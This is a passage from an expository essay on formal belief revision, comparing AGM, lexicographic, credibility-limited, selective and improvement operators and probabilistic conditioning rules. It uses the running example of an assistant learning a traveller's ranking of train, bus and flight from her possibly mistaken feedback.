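| Equating | Make any two hypotheses equally plausible |
| Dogmatic | Leave a chosen set of hypotheses in front and all the others level behind it |
| Plastic | Turn any ordering into any other except the flat one |
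| Amnesic | Return any ordering to the flat one |

Liberatore then works out which abilities ten rules have. Some of them merge levels of plausibility. Very radical revision, for example, puts the hypotheses that fit the input first, in their existing order, and puts all the others on one level. After F ≻ T, the assistant would no longer consider TBF more plausible than BTF. Full meet revision moves only the most plausible hypotheses that fit the input to the front and puts all the others on one level. The four severe rules merge smaller parts of the ordering. Liberatore's radical revision is a variant of very radical revision that treats the least plausible hypotheses as impossible, and it differs from Lin's rule of the same name.

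| Ability | Natural, lexicographic, restrained | Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | Full meet, plain severe | Radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learnable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Damascan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equating | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogmatic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plastic | No | Yes | No | No |
| Amnesic | No | No | No | Yes |

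The correcting ability is the most reassuring for Ana, and it follows almost directly from success. If she states her complete order in one message, only one hypothesis fits, so the assistant has to put that hypothesis ahead of all the others, whatever it believed before.

Reversing the rest of the ordering is less realistic. Liberatore's proof for natural revision has the agent receive the levels of the new ordering one at a time, starting with the least plausible. To reverse the assistant's initial ordering, Ana would have to say that her order is TBF, then that it is BTF or TFB, then that it is BFT or FTB, and finally that it is FBT. If FBT is her real order, the first three statements are false, and no one trying to correct the assistant would send them. Liberatore asks how natural such sequences are, and suggests that the number of revisions a change requires may also matter.

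Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can split levels of plausibility but never merge them, so two hypotheses that differ in plausibility can never become level again. An assistant using one of these rules could reverse its preference between two orders but could never go back to having none. The rank shift can merge levels, as it did with TBF and FBT. Liberatore does not cover this rule, but it is plastic if Ana can send inputs of any form. While some other hypothesis has rank 0, the input "my order is not w" raises w by one rank and leaves the rest unchanged, so she can give any group of hypotheses the same rank one step at a time. If she then says her order is in the group, the whole group moves to rank 0, and she can arrange the remaining orders behind it in the same way.

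Success rules out a return to the flat ordering. Liberatore proves that no rule is amnesic if the agent always believes the input and if a tautology, a sentence true under every hypothesis, changes nothing. Suppose some input left the assistant considering all six orders equally plausible. By success, the input would be true under all six, so it would be a tautology. But a tautology changes nothing, so the ordering must have been flat already. Radical revision avoids this result only because it violates success. If Ana told an assistant using radical revision that her order was FBT, which it considers least plausible, it would end up with no opinion.

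Ana therefore cannot use the revision rule to make an assistant that satisfies success forget what it has inferred about her. Liberatore considers an exception in which the agent responds to a tautology by flattening its ordering, which would let natural revision reach every ordering from every other, but he finds it somewhat artificial. A designer could more simply give Ana a reset button that bypasses the rule.

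### Learning the truth from ordinary remarks

Abilities concern what a well-chosen sequence of inputs could achieve, but Ana is more likely to make simple comparisons without thinking about the assistant's spheres. Suppose her real order is FBT and she repeats three true remarks in rotation: the flight above the train, the flight above the bus, and the bus above the train. Starting from the usual ranks, the assistant considers the following orders possible.

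| Remark | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight above train | BFT, FTB | BFT, FTB | BFT, FTB |
| 2. Flight above bus | FTB | FTB | FTB |
| 3. Bus above train | BFT | FBT | BFT, FBT |
| 4. Flight above train | BFT | FBT | BFT, FBT |
| 5. Flight above bus | FTB | FBT | FBT |
| 6. Bus above train | BFT | FBT | FBT |

The natural assistant alternates between FTB and BFT forever. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, prove a result that explains this. Natural revision can lead to a hypothesis only if, for at least one true remark, the hypothesis starts among the most plausible of those that fit the remark. FBT fails this condition. It fits all three of Ana's remarks, but for each remark, at least one hypothesis that was more plausible at the start also fits. TFB fits "flight above bus", BTF fits "bus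 above train", and BFT and FTB both fit "flight above train".

The rank shift eventually makes FBT the most plausible order, because each true remark improves FBT's position by at least one rank relative to every order that contradicts the remark. This takes longer the less plausible FBT was at the start. The lexicographic assistant needs to hear each remark only once, whatever plausibility ordering it starts from.

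Baltag and colleagues study this kind of convergence in general. In their framework, an agent receives an endless stream of true observations, which eventually includes every true one. The agent identifies the truth in the limit if it eventually believes exactly the true hypothesis and never changes its mind again, even if it doesn't know it has reached the truth. They call a rule universal if, with a suitable starting ordering, it can identify the truth in the limit whenever any learning method can.

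Lexicographic revision is provably universal, and so is conditioning, under which the agent permanently deletes every hypothesis that the input makes false. Natural revision is not universal. Suppose that a traveller enjoys only trains, only buses, or both, and mentions only things she enjoys. If an assistant using natural revision initially considers "both" at least as plausible as "only trains", then hearing that she enjoys trains can never convince it that she enjoys only trains. The same applies to buses. If both narrower hypotheses start ahead and the traveller enjoys both, the assistant switches between "only trains" and "only buses" whenever she goes from mentioning one to mentioning the other. Under lexicographic revision, the assistant concludes that she enjoys both as soon as she has mentioned each.

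This counterexample relies on Ana never mentioning what she dislikes. Baccini and colleagues show that natural revision can always learn the truth when the number of hypotheses is finite and the agent can also observe negations, and that a flat starting ordering always suffices for this. An assistant that began with no opinion about Ana would also conclude FBT after her three remarks under natural revision. The original assistant failed because it started from a guess.

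Even lexicographic revision and conditioning sometimes need an unusual starting ordering. Suppose Ana's spending limit could be any whole number of euros, and she only ever states upper bounds, eventually including the limit itself. The assistant should believe that her limit is the lowest bound it has heard so far. To do this by revision, it has to start by ranking higher limits as more plausible than lower ones, so that no limit is the most plausible before she speaks. If it starts by believing that her limit is 50 euros when it is really 80, every bound she states is compatible with 50, and the assistant never changes its mind. Baltag and colleagues prove that no rule under which an agent keeps its beliefs when an input agrees with them can be universal if the starting ordering must have a most plausible hypothesis in every nonempty set. Spohn's whole-number ranks always meet this requirement.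 The requirement does no harm if Ana also says what she would be willing to pay.

### Feedback with mistakes

These results assume that every observation is true. Baltag and colleagues also consider "fair" streams, which may contain a finite number of errors as long as each one is eventually corrected. Conditioning fails on these streams because a single error can permanently delete the true hypothesis. Lexicographic revision remains universal as long as the agent can observe negations. The proof shows that revising by p, then by any other inputs, and then by "not p" gives the same ordering as leaving out the original p. This is why the corrected slip about flying had no effect on the lexicographic assistant.

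Baccini and colleagues prove that natural revision loses its guarantee even with finitely many hypotheses. In Ana's case, two slips are enough. Suppose the assistant starts with no opinion, and she says truthfully that she ranks the flight above the bus. She then says by mistake that she ranks the train above the bus, and then, also by mistake, that she ranks the bus above the flight. FBT is now the least plausible of the six orders, and for each of her true comparisons, some more plausible order also fits. However often she repeats all three true comparisons, correcting both slips, the assistant will never conclude FBT.

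A stream is still fair only if Ana eventually stops making mistakes, and the inconsistent answers in the kidney study give no reason to expect that she will. Suppose the assistant asks Ana the three comparisons in rotation and one answer in ten is a random slip. Under lexicographic revision, its beliefs depend only on her last three answers. All three are correct about 73 per cent of the time. In a few other cases, the only wrong answer is the oldest and makes the three circular, so the assistant discards it. The assistant therefore believes Ana's real order after about 76 per cent of her answers, and this figure does not improve as she gives more of them.

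An assistant that weighed all of a person's answers together would become steadily more accurate, but it would sometimes have to disbelieve the most recent one.

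## Rules that can reject feedback or accept part of it

Logicians have modified AGM revision in several ways so that an agent can receive an input without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the modified rules non-prioritised belief change, because the input no longer takes priority over the agent's old beliefs. It refers readers to *Non-prioritized Belief Change*, a 2026 book by Eduardo Fermé, Marco Garapa and Maurício Reis, for a longer survey.

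One of these rules, semi-revision, can discard either the input or beliefs that contradict it. In its simplest form it works on a belief base, which for Ana's assistant is the list of things she has told it. The assistant adds her new remark to the list, and if the list is now inconsistent, it removes the items it values least. Suppose the list contains T ≻ B and B ≻ F, and Ana says F ≻ T. The three comparisons form a cycle, but any two are consistent. If the assistant values T ≻ B least, it drops that comparison and concludes BFT. If it values the new remark least, it drops the remark and still believes TBF.

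This procedure fails for belief sets because there is only one inconsistent belief set, so the assistant would have lost the information it needs to choose what to remove. Under most rules for belief sets, the agent therefore first decides whether to accept the input, and revises only if it does. These rules include in the theory the vetting step that defenders of the success postulate leave outside it.

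### Protected beliefs and credible inputs

In David Makinson's screened revision (1997), a set X contains potential core beliefs. The agent's actual core is X ∩ K, the members of X that it currently believes. If the input is consistent with the core, the agent revises by it without giving up any core belief. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose X contains only T ≻ B. If Ana says that she prefers the bus to the train, the assistant ignores her. If she says that she would rather fly than take the train, it accepts the remark but must keep T ≻ B, so it concludes FTB. Ordinary revision would also have left BFT open. The core therefore affects both which remarks the assistant rejects and what it infers from those it accepts.

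X can also contain claims that the agent doesn't yet believe, and these become permanent once the agent believes them. If X contains F ≻ T, the assistant accepts Ana's first remark that she prefers flying and then rejects every later statement that she prefers the train, even if the first remark was a typing mistake.

Sven Ove Hansson and three colleagues introduced credibility-limited revision in 2001. It starts from a set C of credible sentences and an ordinary revision rule ∗:

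K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K ∘ p = K otherwise

The rule violates success but satisfies a weaker postulate, relative success:

p ∈ K ∘ p or K ∘ p = K

After the change, the agent either believes the input or has exactly the beliefs it had before.

The rule can also be stated using spheres, as in a 2012 theorem by Richard Booth, Fermé and others that Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle restate in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021). Each state of the agent has a set H of credible hypotheses, which includes every hypothesis the agent now believes possible, and a plausibility ordering of H alone. If any hypothesis in H makes the input true, the agent adopts the most plausible ones that do. Otherwise, it keeps its old beliefs.

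Suppose the assistant treats every order up to rank 2 as credible, so H contains all of Ana's possible orders except FBT. If she says F ≻ T, the assistant accepts this and concludes that her order is BFT or FTB, as it did under Grove's rule. If she says that her order is flight, bus, train, only FBT fits, so the assistant ignores the message and keeps TBF. Ana therefore gets a flight if she states only the one comparison, but a train if she states her full order, which implies that comparison.

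Credibility-limited revision handles a contradictory message better than revision that satisfies success. No hypothesis fits Ana's circular message, so the assistant ignores it and keeps TBF, whereas success left it believing everything. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces (including supplementary material)*, points out that no AGM rule satisfies the 2012 postulates once contradictory inputs are allowed, even if every consistent sentence is credible. Those postulates require consistent beliefs after every input, while AGM requires the agent to believe even a contradiction. Sauerwald therefore proposes a wider class that contains both AGM and credibility-limited rules.

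Relative success is a weak requirement, since an assistant that never changes its beliefs satisfies it. The vacuity postulate excludes that assistant because it requires the agent to accept anything compatible with its beliefs. But the postulate allows H to contain only the hypotheses that the agent already believes possible, which produces the assistant described earlier whose vetting blocks every correction.

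### Accepting part of a message

In selective revision, the agent replaces the input with something weaker before it revises:

K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p)

The function f usually returns a logical consequence of p. If f(p) is p itself, this is ordinary revision. If f(p) is a tautology, a consistent belief set doesn't change. If f(p) is weaker than p but not a tautology, the agent can accept part of p.

Ana's message that her order is FBT implies F ≻ T, which is credible, so the assistant can revise by F ≻ T and conclude BFT or FTB. It could also have accepted a stronger claim that follows from her message, either "the flight is first", which leads to FTB, or "the train is last", which leads to BFT. Each claim implies two of the three comparisons in her message, and the assistant can't accept both because together they imply FBT. If it has no reason to prefer one, it can accept that at least one of them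 is true. This is equivalent to accepting F ≻ T, which is true in the same three orders, FTB, BFT and FBT. So F ≻ T is a reasonable compromise, but the definition of selective revision doesn't require it.

Richard Booth and Aaron Hunter's trust-sensitive revision gives a principle for choosing f. For each source, the agent groups together the hypotheses that the source can't tell apart. When the source reports p, the agent revises by the claim that the true hypothesis is in one of the groups with at least one member that makes p true. This claim follows from p, so the rule is a kind of selective revision.

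For example, a colleague of Ana's may know only whether flying is her first choice. Her possible orders fall into two groups, those with the flight first (FTB and FBT) and the other four. If the colleague says that Ana's order is FBT, the assistant accepts only that the flight is first, and concludes FTB. If he says that she prefers the bus to the train, both groups contain orders that fit, so the assistant learns nothing.

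By the same method, if Ana has never taken a bus, the assistant might trust her only on the train and the flight. It would then reduce her message that her order is FBT to F ≻ T, which gives a reason for the compromise above. But this assistant would also disregard her if she said that buses frighten her, and it would have to notice when she had taken enough bus trips to judge them. An assistant that treats people as poor judges of their own preferences needs evidence about what they can judge, and often the best source of that evidence is the same people.

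Two-level credibility-limited revision gives a doubtful input a limited effect. Bonanno, who calls it filtered belief revision, and Garapa proposed it independently. The sphere version by Garapa and colleagues has an inner group of spheres and an outer group:

- If the nearest hypotheses that fit the input lie in the inner spheres, the agent revises as usual.
- If they lie in the outer spheres, the agent adds them to the hypotheses it believes possible and removes none.
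- If no sphere contains a hypothesis that fits, the agent changes nothing.

In the middle case, the agent gives up the negation of the input without believing the input. This violates relative success, which lets the agent's beliefs change only if it accepts the input. Weak relative success replaces it and requires only that the agent either believe the input or gain no new beliefs.

Suppose the assistant accepts orders up to rank 1, doubts those at rank 2 and ignores rank 3. After F ≻ T it considers TBF, BFT and FTB possible, the same three orders that remained earlier when it contracted by T ≻ F. If Ana now says she made a mistake and prefers the train, the assistant returns to TBF. A postulate from Garapa and colleagues guarantees this recovery for every doubtful input. If she instead repeats that she would rather fly, the remark no longer contradicts anything the assistant believes, so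 the assistant accepts it and concludes that her order is BFT or FTB. A two-level assistant therefore believes any doubtful claim the second time it hears it, if nothing else has changed its beliefs in between.

### Merging

Unlike the rules so far, merging treats the input and the old beliefs alike, so k ∗ p = p ∗ k, where the sentence k sums up the agent's beliefs. One simple way to merge is to add each order's distance from the assistant's old belief to its distance from the nearest order that fits Ana's remark, and choose the orders with the lowest total.

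If the old belief is TBF and the remark is F ≻ T, every order except FBT has a total of 2, so the assistant rules out only FBT. If Ana gives her full order as FBT, all six orders have a total of 3 and the assistant has no opinion left. Each message adds to the total, so a second identical message would lead the assistant to believe FBT. Minimizing the larger of the two distances instead is no improvement. TBF and FBT both put the bus in the middle, but this method selects the four orders that don't, so the assistant abandons the one point on which it and Ana agreed.

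The table shows how each rule responds to the two messages, starting from TBF. The bookings are based on the remaining orders being equally likely and the options scoring 2, 1 and 0 as before.

| Rule | Orders possible after "flight over train" | Books | Orders possible after "flight, bus, train" | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | BFT, FTB | Flight | FBT | Flight |
| Screened, with T ≻ B protected | FTB | Flight | TBF | Train |
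| Credibility-limited, up to rank 2 | BFT, FTB | Flight | TBF | Train |
| Selective, accepting only F ≻ T | BFT, FTB | Flight | BFT, FTB | Flight |
| Two-level, doubting rank 2 | TBF, BFT, FTB | No preference | TBF | Train |
| Merging by lowest total | All except FBT | Train | All six | No preference |

An assistant with no preference between the three bookings has a good reason to ask Ana a question. The screened and credibility-limited assistants book a train with full confidence right after she ranks the train last.

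### A truth that feedback cannot reach

Suppose that Ana's real order is FBT and that the credible set always consists of the other five orders. If the assistant's original beliefs lie inside the credible set, so does every result of credibility-limited revision. The assistant will then never consider her real order possible, however many remarks she makes.

Ana might not notice why. Suppose she repeats the three true comparisons from the earlier test of repeated feedback: the flight above the train, the flight above the bus, and the bus above the train. In that test, lexicographic revision led to FBT after one round. With FBT excluded, it gives the following results.

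| Remark | Orders the assistant considers possible |
|---|---|
| 1. Flight above train | BFT, FTB |
| 2. Flight above bus | FTB |
| 3. Bus above train | BFT |
| 4. Flight above train | BFT |
| 5. Flight above bus | FTB |
| 6. Bus above train | BFT |

The assistant keeps switching between FTB and BFT, as it did under natural revision. It accepts each comparison, because each fits some credible order, but it can never believe all three at once. If Ana tested it by correcting one comparison at a time, she would see it accept every correction. It would reject her feedback only if she stated her whole order.

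Trust-sensitive revision can fail in the same way. If the assistant trusts Ana only on the train and the flight, nothing she says can separate FBT from BFT and FTB, which start out more plausible.

The Bayesian learner that left out indifference had the same problem. An omission like that can be a mistake, but a designer who sets a credible set excludes hypotheses deliberately. In Ana's case, the excluded order is the one that most contradicts the assistant's original guess, so the assistant is least able to learn from her when its guess is most wrong.

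### Letting the credible set change

One reply is that the credible set can change as feedback arrives. Sauerwald and colleagues say a claim is in an agent's scope if the agent would believe it after revising by it, and they list principles for how the scope might change. Under "denial of contrary", an agent that has just accepted a claim refuses anything that contradicts it. In their example, an agent learns that a camel has two humps and then won't believe that it has none. Under "change of mind", an agent that has just refused a claim will accept it if it comes again.

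Denial of contrary suits facts that an agent has checked, but it is dangerous for feedback. If Ana types "flight" by mistake, the assistant keeps the mistake even if she corrects it at once. Change of mind makes FBT reachable, since Ana only has to state her order twice. A two-level rule whose outer spheres contain every hypothesis gives the same result. Her first message leaves the assistant undecided between TBF and FBT, and the second convinces it. Any orders that the outer spheres leave out remain unreachable.

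Both replies work, but they set the threshold at two messages whatever the evidence. An assistant that has watched Ana choose trains for ten years would give up its belief after two remarks, just like one that guessed her order yesterday. The assistant would also accept feedback from the button on a faulty form on the second press. In the earlier model of reports and slips, the number of answers needed depends on how firm the belief is and how likely a mistake is, which is closer to what Ana's assistant needs.

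Another change is to make the credible set depend on the assistant's current beliefs. Suppose the assistant accepts any order within two disagreements of some order it now considers possible. FBT is three disagreements from TBF, so the assistant at first refuses it. After Ana says F ≻ T, the assistant considers BFT and FTB possible. FBT is only one disagreement from each, so the assistant accepts it if she then states her full order. A speaker can get any order accepted in steps like these. This removes most of the protection, because an impostor could move the assistant from TBF to FBT with the same two messages.

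### Believing a claim once it comes with a reason

A person can sometimes get rejected feedback accepted by adding more information. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example of hearing that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles, which is hard to believe until one learns that the King visited a local school that day.

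The sphere form of credibility-limited revision can't accept the longer story as credible while rejecting the bare claim, because any credible hypothesis that makes the longer story true also makes the bare claim true. Hansson and his colleagues called this property single-sentence closure, meaning that if a sentence is credible, so is everything it implies. Booth and Varzinczak reject it but keep a weaker condition, that if two claims are credible, so is the claim that at least one of them is true.

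Their rule gives each hypothesis a lower rank and an upper rank. When the input p arrives, the agent considers only the hypotheses that make p true. It finds the smallest upper rank among them and keeps those whose lower rank is no greater. If lower ranks never exceed upper ranks, each pair forms an interval, and the agent always keeps at least one hypothesis. This interval-order version satisfies success, and it lets an agent be vague about how plausible a hypothesis is. If the assistant is unsure whether BFT and FTB belong at rank 2 or rank 3, it can give each the interval from 2 to 3, and give FBT exactly rank 3. After F ≻ T, it keeps all three orders, so Ana's later remark that the bus is her second choice no longer contradicts its beliefs.

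The rule can reject inputs once some hypotheses have a lower rank above their upper rank. Booth and Varzinczak call such hypotheses dissonant, and the orderings that allow them biorders. Suppose the assistant has seen Ana take only trains for ten years. It assigns a lower rank of 4 and an upper rank of 2 to the hypothesis that she prefers flying, with no explanation for the trains. It assigns a lower and upper rank of 3 to the hypothesis that she prefers flying but her employer would pay only for trains. If she says only that she prefers flying, the smallest upper rank is 2, and both lower ranks exceed it. No hypothesis survives, so the assistant ignores the remark. If she adds the reason, only the second hypothesis fits what she said, so the smallest upper rank is 3. That hypothesis survives, and the assistant believes her.

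If Ana made the remark without explaining it, a credibility-limited assistant that only excluded the unexplained hypothesis would move to the nearest credible hypothesis that fits. It would conclude that her employer had been paying for the trains, an explanation she never gave. Under Booth and Varzinczak's rule, the assistant waits for Ana to explain, which seems better when there are several possible explanations, each with different consequences for what she would like next.

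A reason can make Ana's claim more credible, even though a claim with a reason attached can never be more probable than the claim alone. The assistant has to judge the claim after hearing a particular message, and a typing mistake that turns "train" into "flight" is unlikely to add a sentence about Ana's employer. The longer message is therefore better evidence that she means what she says, so their rule makes most sense on the report reading. The argument is weaker against an impostor, who can invent a reason as easily as a claim. The rule also burdens Ana, because a person who simply likes flying may have no reason to offer.

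### Who decides what is credible

The formal conditions don't determine which hypotheses belong in the credible set, so that choice needs some other basis. Sauerwald and colleagues restate the result that, if a set of sentences contains the agent's current beliefs, satisfies single-sentence closure, and contains at least one of p and q whenever it contains "p or q", then some credibility-limited rule accepts exactly the sentences in that set.

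Designers could use data about other people to decide which preference orders to exclude. But if 99 per cent of travellers have one of five orders, excluding the sixth would leave a service with a million users unable to learn the preferences of ten thousand of them. Those would be the preferences the designers had least reason to expect. Designers also learn little about Ana from a general survey once she has spoken for herself.

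The assistant could build the credible set from her past behaviour, but that behaviour is the evidence her feedback is supposed to correct. If she took trains because her employer paid for them, a set based on those bookings would exclude her real order for a bad reason and prevent her from explaining it. The assistant would be using its earlier conclusion to judge the evidence against that conclusion.

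Ana could choose the rule herself. She might tell the assistant never to believe that she wants to fly overnight, because she tends to book such flights when tired and regrets them. This option has the best claim to respect her wishes, but it is unclear whether she should be able to withdraw the instruction. If one later message can cancel it, she could do so while tired, which is when she wanted the protection. Making it permanent would leave the assistant following her old view after she has changed her mind. She could require a delay, such as two requests on different days, so that tiredness alone could not undo the rule.

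For most of Ana's preferences, a firm belief gives nearly as much protection as an excluded hypothesis and can still change. With slips at rank 1, a belief of firmness 50 takes 51 contrary answers to reverse. If Ana books twenty trips a year and comments once on each, correcting a mistaken guess about buses would take about two and a half years, which is far too slow. But an impostor with a script could send 51 contrary answers in a minute. The case for permanent exclusion is therefore strongest where a false message could do serious harm and the assistant can't tell who sent it, such as a request to send all of Ana's savings to a stranger. Even there, the assistant could refuse to act without ruling out that she meant it.

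## Rules that shift confidence by degrees

For enough contrary answers to overturn a firm belief, each answer has to weaken it somewhat, even while the assistant still holds it. Revising by reports of what Ana said had this effect. Other rules build this weakening into the update itself, by moving hypotheses within an ordering or changing their probabilities.

### Improvement operators

Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008), in *Improvement Operators*, replace the success postulate with a weaker one. Write B(Ψ) for what an agent believes in state Ψ, where the state includes its ordering of hypotheses, and Ψ ∘ⁿ p for the state after it has changed by the same input p n times in a row. The new postulate is:

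For some n, p ∈ B(Ψ ∘ⁿ p)

The agent may disbelieve the input for a while, but enough repetitions will convince it. Konieczny and Pino Pérez have in mind an agent with some confidence in a source, though not enough to accept whatever the source says.

Their other postulates constrain the whole run of repetitions needed for the agent to believe the input. They prove that this run, treated as a single operation, is an AGM revision. An improvement operator therefore breaks a revision into smaller steps, and ordinary revision is the special case in which one step is enough.

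In the full version of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's operator, each step moves the hypotheses that fit the input one level closer to the centre, relative to those that do not. Starting from Ana's usual ranks, the assistant still believes TBF after she first remarks that she would rather fly than take the train. After a second such remark, TBF, BFT and FTB are tied. After a third, only BFT and FTB remain, the result Grove's rule reached in one step. After a fourth, FBT also ranks ahead of TBF, and the ordering matches the one lexicographic revision produces. Further repetitions change nothing. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that repeating an input enough times always produces the lexicographic ordering.

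The operator needs no number for the strength of the input. Konieczny and Pino Pérez count this as an advantage over Spohn's framework, in which something outside the logic has to supply the degree to which the agent accepts a claim. But the operator's result also does not depend on the size of the gaps between ranks. Suppose Ana has praised trains for years, and the three orders with the flight above the train all have rank 50. Konieczny and Pino Pérez also define the operator directly on ranks, and under that definition a single remark in favour of flying brings all three from rank 50 to rank 1, because no other hypothesis lies in between. Two more remarks convince the assistant that she prefers flying, just as they would if it had only guessed that she liked trains.

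By the earlier results on repeated revision, no rule that satisfies success and ignores tautologies can return an assistant to having no opinion. Improvement operators, which give up success, can do so because they can reach any ordering from any other. Ana can do this in three messages, saying first that her order is FBT, then that she would rather fly than take the train, and then that her order is not TBF. The first message brings FBT level with BFT and FTB, the second brings these three level with BTF and TFB, and the third brings these five level with TBF. She would not need a reset button, but she would have to know the assistant's ordering to choose the messages.

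### Rank shifts of a fixed strength

If the size of the gaps between ranks matters, an assistant can add a fixed number x to the rank of every hypothesis that does not fit the input, then lower all the ranks equally until the lowest is 0. This is the same calculation as revising by a report when a slip has rank x. Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, call these rules "+x improvement operators". The name covers more than it did in 2008, when the postulates allowed only one way to change an ordering. *Decrement Operators in Belief Change* (2019) notes that the literature does not use the term consistently.

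With x = 1, Ana's first three remarks have the same effect as before, but the two operators differ when she repeats herself more often. After ten remarks in favour of flying, the assistant believes F ≻ T with firmness 8, and Ana would have to contradict herself nine times to reverse it. Under the 2008 operator, three contradictions are always enough because its ordering stopped changing at the fourth remark. The fixed shift therefore protects better against slips but is slower to follow a change of mind.

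*Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision* (2016) calls the success postulate "clearly incorrect in cases where evidence is additive", and shows that a shift of any finite strength is a weak improvement operator, which means it meets the basic postulates. The paper also allows infinite ranks, and with these, repeated input no longer guarantees eventual belief. A designer could give an infinite rank to a hypothesis such as "Ana wants to send her savings to a stranger". No number of ordinary remarks would then make the assistant believe it, but the hypothesis would stay in the ordering, and an input of infinite strength could still make the assistant believe it.

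Schwind and colleagues argue that the success postulate makes revision unsuitable for finding the truth from unreliable inputs, because the agent must always believe the latest one. They prove that under the +x rules, the probability that the agent believes exactly the true hypothesis approaches 1 as inputs accumulate, whatever ranks it started with. The proof assumes that one hypothesis is true throughout, that the random choices behind the inputs are independent, and that at every step the true hypothesis is more likely to fit the input than any other given hypothesis is, by at least some fixed margin ε.

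The proof tracks the gap between the true hypothesis and one rival. Each input widens the gap by x, narrows it by x or leaves it unchanged, and on average it widens by at least xε. Over many inputs this drift outweighs the random variation. The proof also shows that if x = 1, ε = 0.2 and the two hypotheses start level, the probability that the true one is no more than ten ranks ahead is at most 0.11 after 200 inputs and at most 0.0003 after 500. In simulations with 64 hypotheses, the agent settled on the true hypothesis within 50 inputs on average when the margin was 0.2, and within 200 when it was above 0.1.

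They assume that each hypothesis enters the input independently of the others, which fails for Ana because "the flight over the train" always brings in BFT, FTB and FBT together. But the proof only needs successive inputs to be independent, so the result still holds if the assistant chooses one of the three comparisons at random each time and Ana's slips are independent of one another. If she misstates a quarter of her answers, the margin is one sixth. The assistant would still fail with the faulty form described earlier, because one fault affects every answer.

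Adding one rank per answer is much more reliable than lexicographic revision. When the assistant asked the three comparisons in rotation and one answer in ten was a slip, the lexicographic assistant was right after about 76 per cent of her answers, and its accuracy never improved. An assistant that starts with no opinion and adds one rank per answer holds the right order at least 97 per cent of the time after fifteen answers, because each comparison is then decided by a majority of five answers. The theorem does not cover a person whose preferences change, and the accumulated ranks make the assistant slow to notice such a change.

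*Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, by Booth, Fermé and colleagues, combines this approach with a credible set. The agent revises by a credible input in the ordinary way, and an input that is not credible only becomes more plausible. In the last section, an assistant that treated ranks up to 2 as credible ignored Ana's statement that her order was FBT, however often she made it. If her first statement instead moves FBT from rank 3 to rank 2, FBT becomes credible, and the assistant accepts it when she repeats the statement.

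### Three ways to change a probability

For the probabilistic rules, we give Ana's six orders weights that fall by a factor of three with each rank: 27 for TBF, 9 each for BTF and TFB, 3 each for BFT and FTB, and 1 for FBT. The weights add up to 52. The three orders with the flight above the train together weigh 7, so the probability of F ≻ T is 7/52, or 0.135.

**Strict conditioning** is the standard Bayesian rule described earlier, which gives the input probability 1. If the assistant conditions on F ≻ T, it assigns 3/7 each to BFT and FTB and 1/7 to FBT.

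**Jeffrey conditioning.** The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted a rule for experiences that make a claim more likely without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth's colour by candlelight. The agent moves the input p to a new probability λ, which may be less than 1. The probability of any other claim q becomes

P′(q) = λ · P(q | p) + (1 − λ) · P(q | ¬p)

The rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of hypotheses that fit p, and does the same for hypotheses that do not. These two properties are the probabilistic counterparts of Darwiche and Pearl's first two conditions on orderings. When λ = 1, the rule is strict conditioning.

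**An odds factor.** In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that an experience should fix how much the odds change instead of where they end up. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, and the rule multiplies them by a constant k:

P′(p) / P′(¬p) = k · P(p) / P(¬p)

If Ana misstates a comparison one time in four, she is three times as likely to answer "flight" when she prefers flying as when she does not, so k = 3. The assistant therefore multiplies the weights of BFT, FTB and FBT by three after each correction.

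The table shows the weights under the odds factor and compares the resulting probability of F ≻ T with the 0.9 set by a Jeffrey shift.

| Corrections | TBF | BTF and TFB, each | BFT and FTB, each | FBT | F ≻ T, odds × 3 | F ≻ T, Jeffrey shift to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| One | 27 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.318 | 0.9 |
| Two | 27 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 0.583 | 0.9 |
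| Three | 27 | 9 | 81 | 27 | 0.808 | 0.9 |
| Then "train over flight" once | 27 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 0.583 | 0.1 |

Under the odds factor, the assistant still books a train after one correction. After two, it considers it more likely than not that Ana prefers flying to the train, but the train, bus and flight all have an expected score of exactly 1. The flight only ties with the train because it is one place above the train in BFT and FTB, while the train is two places above the flight in TBF. The third correction raises the flight's expected score to 1.31, and the assistant books it.

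### What strict conditioning costs

Strict conditioning deletes hypotheses permanently. If Ana's message was a typing mistake and she corrects it at once, the assistant has to condition on T ≻ F, which now has probability 0. This requires dividing by 0, so the rule gives no answer.

An AGM assistant would not have this difficulty. It fully believes F ≻ T after the first message, but it keeps the hypotheses it has rejected in their outer spheres and returns to them when she contradicts herself. AGM revision and strict conditioning both make the assistant accept the input and exclude TBF, but only strict conditioning prevents it from ever returning to TBF. An AGM belief is therefore a weaker commitment than probability 1.

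Strict conditioning is much safer when the input is "Ana answered 'flight'", because nothing she says later can make that false. With a slip rate of one in four, conditioning on the answer gives the same numbers as the odds factor of three.

### Fixing the result or fixing the evidence

The Jeffrey shift in the table sets the assistant's confidence in F ≻ T to 0.9, whatever it was before. The odds factor multiplies the prior odds by a fixed amount, so the result depends on where the assistant started. Neither rule makes F ≻ T certain. Repeating the Jeffrey shift leaves the confidence at 0.9, while repeating the odds factor changes it further each time.

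Under the Jeffrey shift, the first remark multiplies the odds of F ≻ T by about 58, and the second leaves them unchanged. The shift gives the most weight to the remarks the assistant least expected, although these are the most likely to be slips. It can even lower the probability of a preference that Ana confirms. If the assistant already gave F ≻ T a probability of 0.95, her confirmation would bring it down to 0.9.

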